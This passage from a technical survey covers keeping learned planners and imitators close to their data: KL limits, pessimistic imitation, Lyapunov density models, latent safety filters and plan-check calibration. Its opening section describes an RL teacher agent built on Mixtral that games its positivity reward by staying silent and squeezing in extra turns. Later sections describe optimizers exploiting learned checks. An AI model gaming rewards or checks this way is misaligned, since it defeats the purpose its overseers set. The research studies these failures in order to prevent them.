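Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. A copy of the model played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a second model, and the reference policy was Mixtral itself. A fixed penalty for each token was hard to tune because the agent could ignore a small one once it found a high-reward strategy, while a large one stopped it from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Even the higher limit averages less than 0.08 nats per token.

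The agent learned to stay silent, because silence from the teacher tends to bring silence from the student, and an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more turns and collect more rewards.

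A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but not of the people it imitates. They didn't measure how often real teachers do this, and Mixtral learned from text in general, where blank replies may be more common than in classrooms. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

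Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower average KL per token, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A low average per step can therefore mean that the policy switched early and then continued for a long time with little additional KL.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer steering an imitator into a simple pattern, in this case silence, for a small, mostly one-time penalty. In the theorem, the pattern is simple because "pursue the reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

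### A pessimistic imitator

Their remedy is to change the reference instead of the limit. The imitator keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three hypotheses about a driver at a closed bridge are still plausible:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Average | Lowest |
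|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 85% | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Turn back | 10% | 13% | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Drive on | 0% | 2% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the three equally assigns a 4% probability to driving on, and an optimizer can amplify that. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability, so any policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator never drives on. More generally, if the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the demonstrator.

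However, the lowest probabilities add up to only 70%, and the imitator asks a human for help the remaining 30% of the time. An optimizer limited by the imitator must also be allowed to stop and ask, because every action may have probability zero in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proves that the imitator's requests become rare. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so the probability can exceed a fixed level, such as 10%, at only finitely many steps. A cautious threshold for plausibility makes the true hypothesis more likely to survive, but it also keeps more hypotheses that can disagree.

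Nobody can run the exact version, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate it in practice is an open question. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every important hypothesis. They also expect any such limit to hold back a system that could outperform people by doing something people wouldn't.

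The same caution would block useful recombinations. No driver in the log has gone from A through M to D, so when a vehicle reaches M from A, one plausible hypothesis is that drivers from A never head for D. The pessimistic imitator then assigns the leg to D zero probability and requests help, even if the vehicle has enough charge to get there.

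## Does staying near the data now ensure that the plan can stay there later?

An action can satisfy a limit on single steps and still lead to a state where every available action violates it. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a diagram of an agent choosing between two actions. Both are common enough in the data to pass a density test. After action 2, the agent can keep choosing actions that pass. Action 1 leads inevitably to states where every available action is rare in the data, so by the time the test rejects anything, the agent has no acceptable alternative.

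A log can contain such dead ends even though it also records what happened after action 1. If an action makes up 10% of the log and always leads to the same state, that state should make up about 10% too. But many recordings may end there, or operators may have done a hundred different things next, in which case each of those actions makes up only 0.1% of the log.

### Sets that a system can stay in

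Control engineers call a set of states control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. For a car approaching a wall, the set of states at least a metre from the wall isn't control-invariant, because a fast car two metres away can't stop in time. Adding the condition that the car is slow enough to stop before it comes within a metre of the wall makes the set control-invariant.

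Kang and colleagues apply this idea to state-action pairs. They look for a control-invariant set in which every pair has a density of at least c in the data. Their Lyapunov density model (LDM) provides such a set for each value of c. It takes its name from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller can keep a system close to a resting point. An LDM is a function G(s, a) with two properties:

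- After any pair (s, a), which leads to the state s′, there is a next action a′ with G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).
- G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a), where P is the density of the pair in the data.

Suppose the system starts with a pair for which G ≤ −log c. The first property means there is always a next action that keeps G at or below −log c, so the system can stay within this bound forever. The second means that every pair within the bound has a density of at least c.

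Many functions have both properties, and some of them reject almost everything. The least restrictive LDM is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)]

The maximum occurs at the rarest pair on a trajectory, and the minimum is achieved by the actions that make this rarest pair as common as possible. The score therefore gives the lowest density that the system will encounter, now or later, with those actions.

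Nobody can search through every infinite sequence of actions, but a backup gives the same answer:

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), the smallest G(s′, a′) over the next actions a′}

The calculation starts with G = −log P and repeats this update until the scores stop changing. The update resembles the value backup used to join trajectories, except that it keeps the worst step's score instead of adding up rewards.

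### A common turn with a poor score

Suppose a vehicle at a junction can turn left onto a ring road or right onto a one-way ramp down to a dock. Most recordings end when the vehicle reaches the dock. The few that continue show ten different manoeuvres there, none of which leads back out.

| State and action | Share of the log | −log P | After one backup | After two backups | Lowest density ahead |
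|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 20% |
| Ring road, keep circling | 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 20% |
| Junction, turn right | 30% | 1.20 | 1.24 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Ramp, drive down | 29% | 1.24 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Dock, each of ten manoeuvres | 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Turning right is the most common pair in the log, yet it gets the worst score because each backup carries the dock's score one step further back. With a threshold of 5%, or 3.00 on the log scale, a density test accepts both turns, while the LDM accepts only the left one. If the ramp allowed two-way traffic and enough recordings showed vehicles reversing up it, the minimum over next actions would select reversing, and the right turn would score well.

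A poor score here means that the log contains little data on what to do at the dock, not that the dock is dangerous. If the trip is supposed to end there, the vehicle needs no further data, and the LDM should not reject the turn. Recordings that stop at the destination would cause this problem on every successful route. A designer can avoid it by adding a "stay parked" action at the end of each completed trip and counting it as supported.

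### Why checking more steps isn't enough

A planner could instead apply the density test to several steps at once. In the example, a three-step check would extend as far as the dock. But Kang and colleagues show that for any number of steps H, there is a log on which an H-step check fails, even if the planner knows the environment and the data distribution perfectly.

Their agent moves along a number line, starting from 0, and earns more for moving right. For H = 10, the log contains single steps to the right from positions 0 to 9, single steps to the left from positions 0 to −9, and standing still at −10. Each of these 21 position-action pairs makes up 1/22 of the log, or 4.5%. The remaining 4.5% is at position 10, spread over, say, a hundred different actions. Each of the ten steps to the right is well represented in the log, so the planner takes the first. At position 1, the log's only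 action is another step to the right, so the agent can no longer turn back without leaving the data. An LDM with a threshold of 4.5% rejects that first step because it leads to position 10, where every action falls below the threshold. It accepts the route left because the agent can stand still at −10 forever.

A test on states alone wouldn't detect the trap either, because position 10 is as common in the log as position 5. Only the individual actions at position 10 are rare.

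How much an LDM rules out depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed one for a simple system that spirals outwards unless something pushes it back. When the logged actions were random and mostly weak, much of the space had a high density, but the system could stay at that density only from a tiny region near the centre. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilized the system, the LDM kept most of the high-density region. Logs from competent operators usually include examples of how to continue from the states they reach, so using a density test alone may cause less trouble with those logs.

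### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and colleagues learn an LDM from a log by training one neural network to estimate density and another to learn G through backups on the logged transitions. Each backup takes the minimum score over next actions, which tends to select actions whose scores are underestimated, so they add a penalty that raises the scores of unlogged actions.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopper to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and choosing insulin doses to keep a patient's blood glucose near a target. The logs held between 1 million and 8.5 million transitions. At each step, the planner sampled at least 1,024 actions, discarded those that failed a test, and took the one with the best predicted result. The LDM planner performed best on all three tasks, ahead of planners that used a density threshold or the disagreement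 among five dynamics models. A planner with no test rarely succeeded.

The hopper fell over when the threshold was loose and reached its goal at an intermediate setting. When the threshold was strict, it stood still, which would keep it near the data indefinitely.

These planners looked only one step ahead, the setting where a density test is most short-sighted. The experiments therefore don't show how an LDM compares with a density test over 10 or 20 steps. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also gave a low density to the points where trials had ended early, and backups spread these low values to earlier states. The paper describes this labelling only for LDM training, so part of the LDM's lead may come from information about where failures happened.

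### When the score is only approximate

The guarantee weakens if the backup includes a discount factor γ, which multiplies the score of the next pair. Each pair's score can then be up to 1/γ times as high as the one before it. Even with perfect learning, the guarantee for step t becomes

log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ × log c

With c = 1% and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed density after ten steps is about two in a million. Kang and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for the glucose task and no discount for the other two. Without a discount, the guarantee doesn't weaken in this way, but their error bound must also assume that the scores settle after a limited number of steps. Replanning renews the guarantee at each step, as long as some action still passes.

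Learning errors weaken the guarantee further. In the bound, the average error in each fit is multiplied by a constant for how much density can change along a trajectory, then divided by the density threshold c. The division is needed because the average is taken over the data, so a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the log can have an error 100 times the average. An LDM is therefore least reliable at loose thresholds, which admit rare pairs.

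The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) extends the idea to random outcomes by averaging the best next score over the possible next states. This average can hide a state with little data ahead. Suppose an action leads nine times out of ten to a state with a density of 10% ahead, and otherwise to one with 0.1% ahead. The average score is 2.76, equivalent to a density of 6.3%, so the action passes a 5% threshold despite the one-in-ten chance of reaching the low-density state. Using the worst possible outcome instead would reject the action, but if the dynamics include Gaussian noise, every outcome is possible and the worst-case rule would reject everything.

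Han and colleagues use their score to guide an agent after training. The agent simulates several trajectories, selects segments that meet the Lyapunov condition, and places them at the start of its input as examples to follow. They report up to a twofold reduction in cost and failure on simulated safety benchmarks. Their density estimates how often the agent's own policy visits a pair in its learned model. They link this estimate to the log with a concentrability coefficient, which limits how far the best policy's discounted visits to any pair, summed over all steps, can exceed that pair's density in the log.

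### Safety filters inside a world model

The three tasks of Kang and colleagues had at most 12 state variables. A robot's camera images contain thousands of pixels, so researchers use a world model to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. A latent safety filter uses this state to check each action that a policy proposes, and overrides actions that look unsafe.

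*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early filter of this kind to keep a system near safe demonstrations. The method trains a function to be positive on logged states and negative on states that the model reaches by taking one unlikely action. It also penalizes the function for falling too fast along logged actions, which encourages control invariance but doesn't guarantee it. The method assumes that no demonstration contains a state from which failure is already unavoidable.

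*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) starts from known failures instead. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the robot has failed, for example by spilling something. Without discounting, the safety value is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) over the available actions}

This is the LDM backup with the signs reversed. V is the worst margin the robot will face if it steers as well as possible, and a negative value means failure is unavoidable. The filter learns V entirely from imagined trajectories, so it inherits the model's mistakes.

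In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in which the training data didn't show a simulated car entering one of the forbidden areas. When the model simulates the car driving in, the next predicted image shows it somewhere safe instead. The filter would learn from these predictions that driving in is harmless.

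The UNISafe filter treats unfamiliar transitions as failures, in addition to known failures. It classifies a transition as unfamiliar when several networks' predictions of the next latent state disagree by more than a calibrated threshold. Its backup policy then steers the robot away from states that lead to either kind of failure.

In a car experiment where the training data contained no failures, a filter based on the density of the predicted state alone recognized only 56% of unsafe states. Using the density of the state and action together raised this to 87%, and using disagreement raised it to 95%. State density alone can miss unsafe states because a model can predict a familiar state after an unfamiliar action, as with the car that jumped to safety.

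They then tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each result covers 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter counts as failure | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filtered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
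| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Avoiding both kinds of failure worked better than avoiding either alone, although the filter trained only on successful runs was also trained on less data. UNISafe still failed in a fifth of the trials. Another version, which counted ordinary randomness as unfamiliarity, failed in 18% of trials but left 28% unfinished.

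Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their backup doesn't account for inherent randomness in what happens next. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's treatment of unfamiliar transitions and adds a network that shifts the predicted distribution of next states, so that training can allow for other plausible outcomes.

### The price of avoiding the unfamiliar

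A filter can also reject so much that the robot stalls. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) ran UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to carry a globe past a vase. When they disturbed the world model's timing or gave it delayed observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they tested, but it classified states as unfamiliar so often that the arm repeatedly stalled.

Better calibration can't solve this if the latent state omits what separates a safe action from an unsafe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the resulting loss of safe actions by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 300 of 1,000 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 300 to catch every unsafe transition in the data. In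 the paper's navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and unsafe transitions. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

Mootz and colleagues also use a simpler test for dead ends. They call a state recoverable if a fixed backup policy, started there, avoids failure for H steps and ends in a set of states where that policy is known to remain safe. A finite rollout is then enough to establish that the policy stays safe indefinitely, without a search over every possible action sequence. A designer could apply the same idea to support by requiring every plan to keep available a way to stop that the data cover well.

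However, their probabilistic guarantee covers each step separately, limiting the chance of leaving the recoverable set to at most a chosen δ. With δ = 1%, the bounds for a 50-step plan add up to 50%.

### Supported for ever, but still new

An LDM scores a plan's continuation by its rarest pair, so the score doesn't reflect whether the pairs have ever occurred in that order. If the log in the earlier battery example records only places, and vehicles can park at D, the LDM accepts the route from A through M to D, even though nobody has driven it and the battery may run out on the way.

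If the log also records the charge, the LDM rejects the leg to D but still accepts the leg from A to M, because the vehicle can continue to C and park there. Latent states can also leave out such facts, for example an object's temperature, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes as hard to judge from camera images.

Staying near the data also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. They bound the gap between a planner's predicted and actual reward, but only by assuming that the model's error shrinks as data density rises.

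Cao and Bansal show how that assumption can fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The networks had all been trained on the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction.

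Their own filter compares each prediction with the next observation. It then uses the lowest safety value within a radius around the predicted state, and this radius grows with recent errors. The filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed observations, it also prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. But it can react only to errors that have already appeared, so a planner can't use it to detect a slippery road before the car sets out.

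## How should a plan be checked, and how well do checks predict failure?

A check that runs before the plan starts has no observations to compare with the predictions, so it must use scores for the imagined steps. A score might be the disagreement among several models about a step, or the distance from a window of steps to the nearest logged window. The designer then needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision.

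### Three plans and three rules

Suppose each step in a plan gets a score, and a higher score means less support. One rule rejects the plan if any step scores above 1, another if the scores total more than 5, and a third if they average more than 0.5.

| Plan | Worst step | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nine steps at 0.1 and one at 2 | 2 (reject) | 2.9 (accept) | 0.29 (accept) |
| B: ten steps at 0.8 | 0.8 (accept) | 8 (reject) | 0.8 (reject) |
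| C: forty steps at 0.2 | 0.2 (accept) | 8 (reject) | 0.2 (accept) |

The right rule depends on how plans fail. The bad step in plan A might be a jump through a wall, which ruins the plan however good the other nine steps are. In plan B no step stands out, but small errors at every step can add up, and only the total and the average reflect this. The total also penalizes length, so a limit that suits ten-step plans rejects plan C, even though its steps are much better supported than plan B's. The average removes this penalty, but an optimizer can then hide a bad step by adding easy ones.

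A designer can also stop a plan at the first violation and keep the steps before it. If the bad step in plan A is the seventh, the designer keeps the first six. A limit of 5 on the running total cuts plan B after 6 steps and plan C after 25. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both kinds of limit, stopping a rollout when the estimated loss of information is too large at a single step or along the path so far. *PLUME* (2026), a planner for robot hands, adds up the log-likelihoods of the transitions in each generated plan and stops execution when the average of these totals falls below a threshold. The designer can tune the threshold by running trials without early stopping and analysing them afterwards.

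### Pruning plans in MOPP

*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) describes MOPP, an early planner of this kind that combines the worst-step rule with the total. MOPP samples 100 or 1,000 plans from a widened version of the behaviour policy and runs them through three dynamics models. It scores each step by the largest squared distance between any two models' predictions, and discards every plan that has a step above the threshold. If fewer than 20% of the plans survive, it adds back the rejected plans with the lowest total scores until it has 20%. It then averages the actions of the remaining plans, giving more weight to plans with higher predicted reward, and executes the first action.

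The score measures disagreement among the three models rather than density, so a rare step can pass if all three predict the same outcome. This is deliberate, because a model may generalise well to sparse regions where the dynamics are simple. In a test on a simulated walker, a threshold of 2 worked better than 0.1 or 10.

The usual threshold was near the 85th percentile of the scores in the log, so about 15% of logged state-action pairs would fail. If steps were independent, 72% of two-step plans made of logged pairs would pass, but only 20% of ten-step plans. MOPP's plans were 2 to 10 steps long, so the longest ones would often need the fallback even if nothing was wrong with them. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so more plans pass than these figures suggest.

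Because of the fallback, MOPP also always returns an action, even if every candidate is bad. Pruning improved the walker's results when the planner sampled moderately unusual actions. It stopped helping with the widest sampling, because most candidates were bad and the planner still had to keep a fifth of them.

### Scoring the last eight transitions

In-Distribution Imagination (IDI) is the window test by Kim and Sreenath described earlier. In their experiments, each window holds eight transitions, and the encoder compresses each window's nine states and eight actions into 64 numbers. Kim and Sreenath train the encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls together windows from nearby moments of the same trajectory and pushes apart windows from different trajectories. The score uses the ten nearest logged windows, and the cut-off is the 95th percentile of the logged windows' own scores. IDI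 discards the transition that crosses the cut-off and limits every rollout to ten steps.

This training may work against stitching. If a window begins like one logged trajectory and ends like another, it could score poorly even when the join is valid, because the encoder has learned to keep the two apart. Kim and Sreenath didn't test this.

They tested whether the score detects bad rollouts on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They started rollouts from logged states that the model hadn't trained on and compared the predictions with what happened. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen high-error rollout scores worse than a randomly chosen low-error one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

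| Score | Correlation with rollout error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among seven models | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| One-step error | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain window distance | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| IDI | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Over the first ten steps, the rollout error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 while disagreement changed little. Replacing disagreement with a plain window distance produced three-quarters of the gain in AUROC, and the learned encoder produced the rest.

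The correlation of 0.94 may overstate how well the method predicts error, though. At the first step of a rollout, the window holds seven real transitions and one imagined one, and by the eighth step all of them are imagined. The score can therefore rise just because the rollout is longer, and the error rises with length too. A count of imagined steps might also have correlated well with the error, but the comparison doesn't include one.

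IDI is meant to produce better training data. Kim and Sreenath gave the learner 100 of the original 1,000 episodes, added imagined transitions, and measured the return of the resulting policy.

| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| 100 episodes | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| 100 episodes and 5-step rollouts | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
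| 100 episodes and 10-step rollouts | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| 100 episodes and rollouts cut by disagreement | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| 100 episodes and rollouts cut by IDI | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |

IDI recovered between 77% and 80% of the return lost by using less data. Cutting rollouts by disagreement came within 1.7 to 4.1 points of IDI, despite being much worse at detecting bad rollouts. Detection was tested on only one robot, HalfCheetah, where IDI's policy was slightly better, by less than the spread between training runs.

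The accepted rollouts were also short, averaging 6.2 steps on HalfCheetah, 4.8 on Hopper and 3.7 on Walker2d, so an eight-transition window usually covered all the imagined steps and some real history. These experiments provide little evidence about plans much longer than the window, in which a slow drift could pass the check in every window.

### When a stricter test makes things worse

Ni and colleagues used a test of single steps to limit their long rollouts. It cuts a rollout when the disagreement among 100 models exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement on logged pairs. The only other limit is the length of the task. The table shows the results of making the test stricter. Its second column gives the average number of steps before a false alarm if steps were independent and no less familiar than the logged ones.

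| Quantile | Steps before a false alarm | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL walking and running | Adroit robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no false alarms | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 |
| 99% | 99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 |

The loosest test did best in all three groups, even though longer rollouts give prediction errors more time to grow. Strict thresholds ended rollouts early, which brought back the overestimated values that short rollouts had caused.

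*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains one way this happens. Suppose a robot's logged positions run from 0 to 10 metres along a corridor, it can move one metre per step, and every rollout starts at a logged position and lasts five steps. The robot can reach 15 metres only on the last step of a rollout. A backup at 14 metres uses the estimated value of being at 15 metres, but no rollout continues from there, so nothing corrects that estimate. If the network's estimate for 15 metres is 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, backups will set the value of 14 metres to 99 and that of 10 metres to about 95, and the policy will head for the one reachable position whose value was never corrected.

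To separate this from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. Existing methods penalize model uncertainty, so their penalties vanish when the model is perfect, and they failed completely on most tasks. On a walking task, the estimated values would have required rewards of around 100 million per step, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. In a simpler environment, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states fixed learning.

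A support test can create the same problem when it rejects every action from a state, because rollouts stop there but backups still use the state's value. Some other mechanism then has to keep the values from getting too high. Sims and colleagues use deliberately pessimistic value estimates. IDI penalizes departures from the behaviour policy, which may be why it works with rollouts of four to six steps. Ni and colleagues removed such penalties, so their learner depended on long rollouts.

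IDI's comparison also used seven models, while Ni and colleagues used 100. When Ni and colleagues cut their ensemble to 20 models and then to 5, their average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 71.6 and then to 65.9. They also added a normalising layer that limits how far a model's prediction can jump in one step. In their illustration, the predicted states of a model without this layer blew up after about ten steps. Disagreement may therefore be a better warning sign than IDI's test suggests, but nobody has compared these larger ensembles with a window score on the same rollouts.

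Long rollouts did poorly where the log covered only a narrow range of behaviour. On 15 datasets of medium quality and narrow coverage, the method was among the best on only 3. On the ant mazes it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based alternative. Ni and colleagues also followed the common practice of choosing two settings per dataset by performance in the true environment, which an operator with only a log can't do.

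### Checking a finished plan

A diffusion planner produces all the steps of a plan together, so a check can examine the complete plan before any step is executed. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) adds noise to a finished plan, lets the diffusion model remove it, and measures how far the restored plan is from the original. The restoration gap is the average of this distance over several draws of noise. A plan that runs through a wall should have a large gap, because the model tends to restore it to something closer to its training data. A new combination of feasible pieces can have a small gap, because the model builds its plans from such pieces. The restoration gap therefore tolerates useful recombination better than a search for the nearest complete training trajectory would.

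Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold limits both false alarms and missed failures. However, the proof assumes that the model's corrections are small for every good plan and larger by a fixed margin for every bad one, which is most of what a user would want to establish. They tested the assumption's consequence in one maze, where plans that crossed a wall counted as bad, and found that these plans did have larger gaps.

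Lee and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the gap and used it to steer the planner towards smaller gaps. The score rose from 123.5 to 135.4 in the largest maze, and the average score for stacking blocks with a robot arm rose from 48.8 to 58.2. But performance fell as the planning budget grew. The check had become part of the objective, so the search found bad plans whose gap the network underestimated, just as it would exploit errors in the model. They reduced this problem by measuring how much each part of the plan contributed to the predicted gap and penalizing abrupt changes in those contributions, which raised the maze score to 143.9.

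*DUO* (2026) applies a related score to windows of trajectories. The score combines how well Diffuser reconstructs a window with how sensitively Diffuser's internal activity responds. It was near chance at distinguishing a medium-quality policy's trajectories from those in a log of the policy's whole training up to that level. Such a log contains many similar trajectories, so a support test arguably should accept the medium-quality policy's trajectories.

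*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, SAGE, which checks only the beginning of each plan. One network learns a compressed representation of states, and another predicts the next compressed state from the current one and the action. For each candidate plan, SAGE averages the difference between predicted and planned states over the first ten steps. It drops the worst 20% of candidates, subtracts a small penalty from the value of each remaining one, and picks the best. The planner executes one action and then plans again, so SAGE can check later steps when they come near the start of a new plan.

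To test the score, the researchers took logged trajectories and shuffled the actions within a short stretch. The score separated the altered steps from the rest with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.99. In a separate comparison, simpler models that predicted the next state directly reached 0.88, against 0.98 for SAGE. These figures would probably be lower for real planning errors. Training penalizes the predictor for staying accurate when the actions come from the wrong sequence, so the test faults closely resemble those it was trained to detect.

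The effect on performance was smaller but consistent. Over 18 tasks, the average score rose from 95.6 to 97.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.8 points for the gain. The gain was largest in a simulated kitchen (3.8 points) and not statistically significant in the two-dimensional mazes, where the planner already scored near the maximum. Checking 20 or more steps could reduce performance, partly because a brief impossible stretch has little effect on a long average, as in plan A. Because SAGE ranks candidates against each other and has no absolute threshold, it keeps 80% of them even if all are impossible.

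Even a score that tracked prediction error perfectly could be a poor guide to which plans fail. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) measured both prediction error and plan success on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, with 256 trajectories at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. Prediction error was higher in less familiar settings, but the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. One possible reason is that the effect of an error depends on where it occurs. An error of 9 centimetres would make the delivery robot fail at the narrow doorway but would be harmless in the middle of a wide corridor.

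### False alarms over a whole plan

A threshold that seems generous for one step can be far too strict for a plan. If a test wrongly flags 1% of normal steps and steps are independent, it rejects 63% of normal 100-step plans (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). IDI's cut-off rejects 5% of logged windows. If these rejections are also independent, rollouts from a perfect model following the logged behaviour would average 7.6 steps out of ten, so IDI would shorten some rollouts even without model errors.

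In practice, alarms tend to cluster because neighbouring steps have similar scores. With a 1% false alarm rate at each of 100 steps, the test could reject anywhere from 1% of normal plans, if all steps always gave the same result, to all of them, if no plan ever triggered more than one alarm.

Conformal prediction sets thresholds from the ranking of scores on fresh data, without assuming a particular distribution. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) covers a whole plan by dividing the permitted error rate equally among its steps. For a 5% rate over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. This works however the steps are correlated, but setting such an extreme threshold requires at least 1,999 calibration trajectories.

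A better method is to keep only the highest score from each normal trajectory:

1. Collect n normal trajectories that played no part in training the model.
2. Record the maximum score of each one.
3. Sort the maxima and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms.

With 99 trajectories and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. A new normal trajectory is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its maximum exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves this from the fact that every step is below the threshold exactly when the highest one is. A 5% rate requires only 19 trajectories, however long the plan is.

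The trajectories have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability, but steps within a trajectory can be correlated in any way. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) applies the same approach to the distance between predicted and real states, which can give an error radius that a new trajectory has a 95% chance of staying within. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses trajectory maxima to calibrate an alarm for a two-armed robot. It first smooths the scores over 50 steps so that a brief spike doesn't determine the maximum.

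Calibration controls only the false-alarm rate. A detector that gave every trajectory a random score would still have a 5% false-alarm rate after calibration, but it would catch only 5% of the failures. Measuring how many failures a detector catches requires failed plans, which calibration does not need.

One threshold for the whole plan can also miss abnormal scores, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes it as simple but conservative. Suppose a robot's score normally reaches 5 when its gripper touches an object but stays below 1 while the arm moves freely. A threshold near 5 will miss a score of 4 during free movement, even though that is highly abnormal. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) lets the threshold vary over time by adding a margin to the average score at each step. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using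 Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) instead gives each step's score its own weight before taking the maximum. It chooses the weights on one set of trajectories and the threshold on another, because reusing the same set would break exchangeability.

Even a correct 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all normal plans. If a tenth of a vehicle's trips are in rain and all the false alarms occur on those trips, half of the rainy trips will trigger one. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), a paper on designing proteins, points out that a guarantee for each case is impossible without strong assumptions.

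### When an optimizer chooses the plan

The ranking argument holds only if the new plan comes from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. A planner breaks this condition by executing the plan that looks best among thousands. The check may then raise more false alarms than the designer expects, because the best plans are often unusual. It may also miss most failures. Suppose a planner considers 9,000 candidates, 1% of them are impossible, and a check has a 95% chance of catching each impossible plan, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 90 impossible plans gets through is 99%. If impossible plans have higher predicted rewards than possible ones, the planner will choose an impossible plan almost every time.

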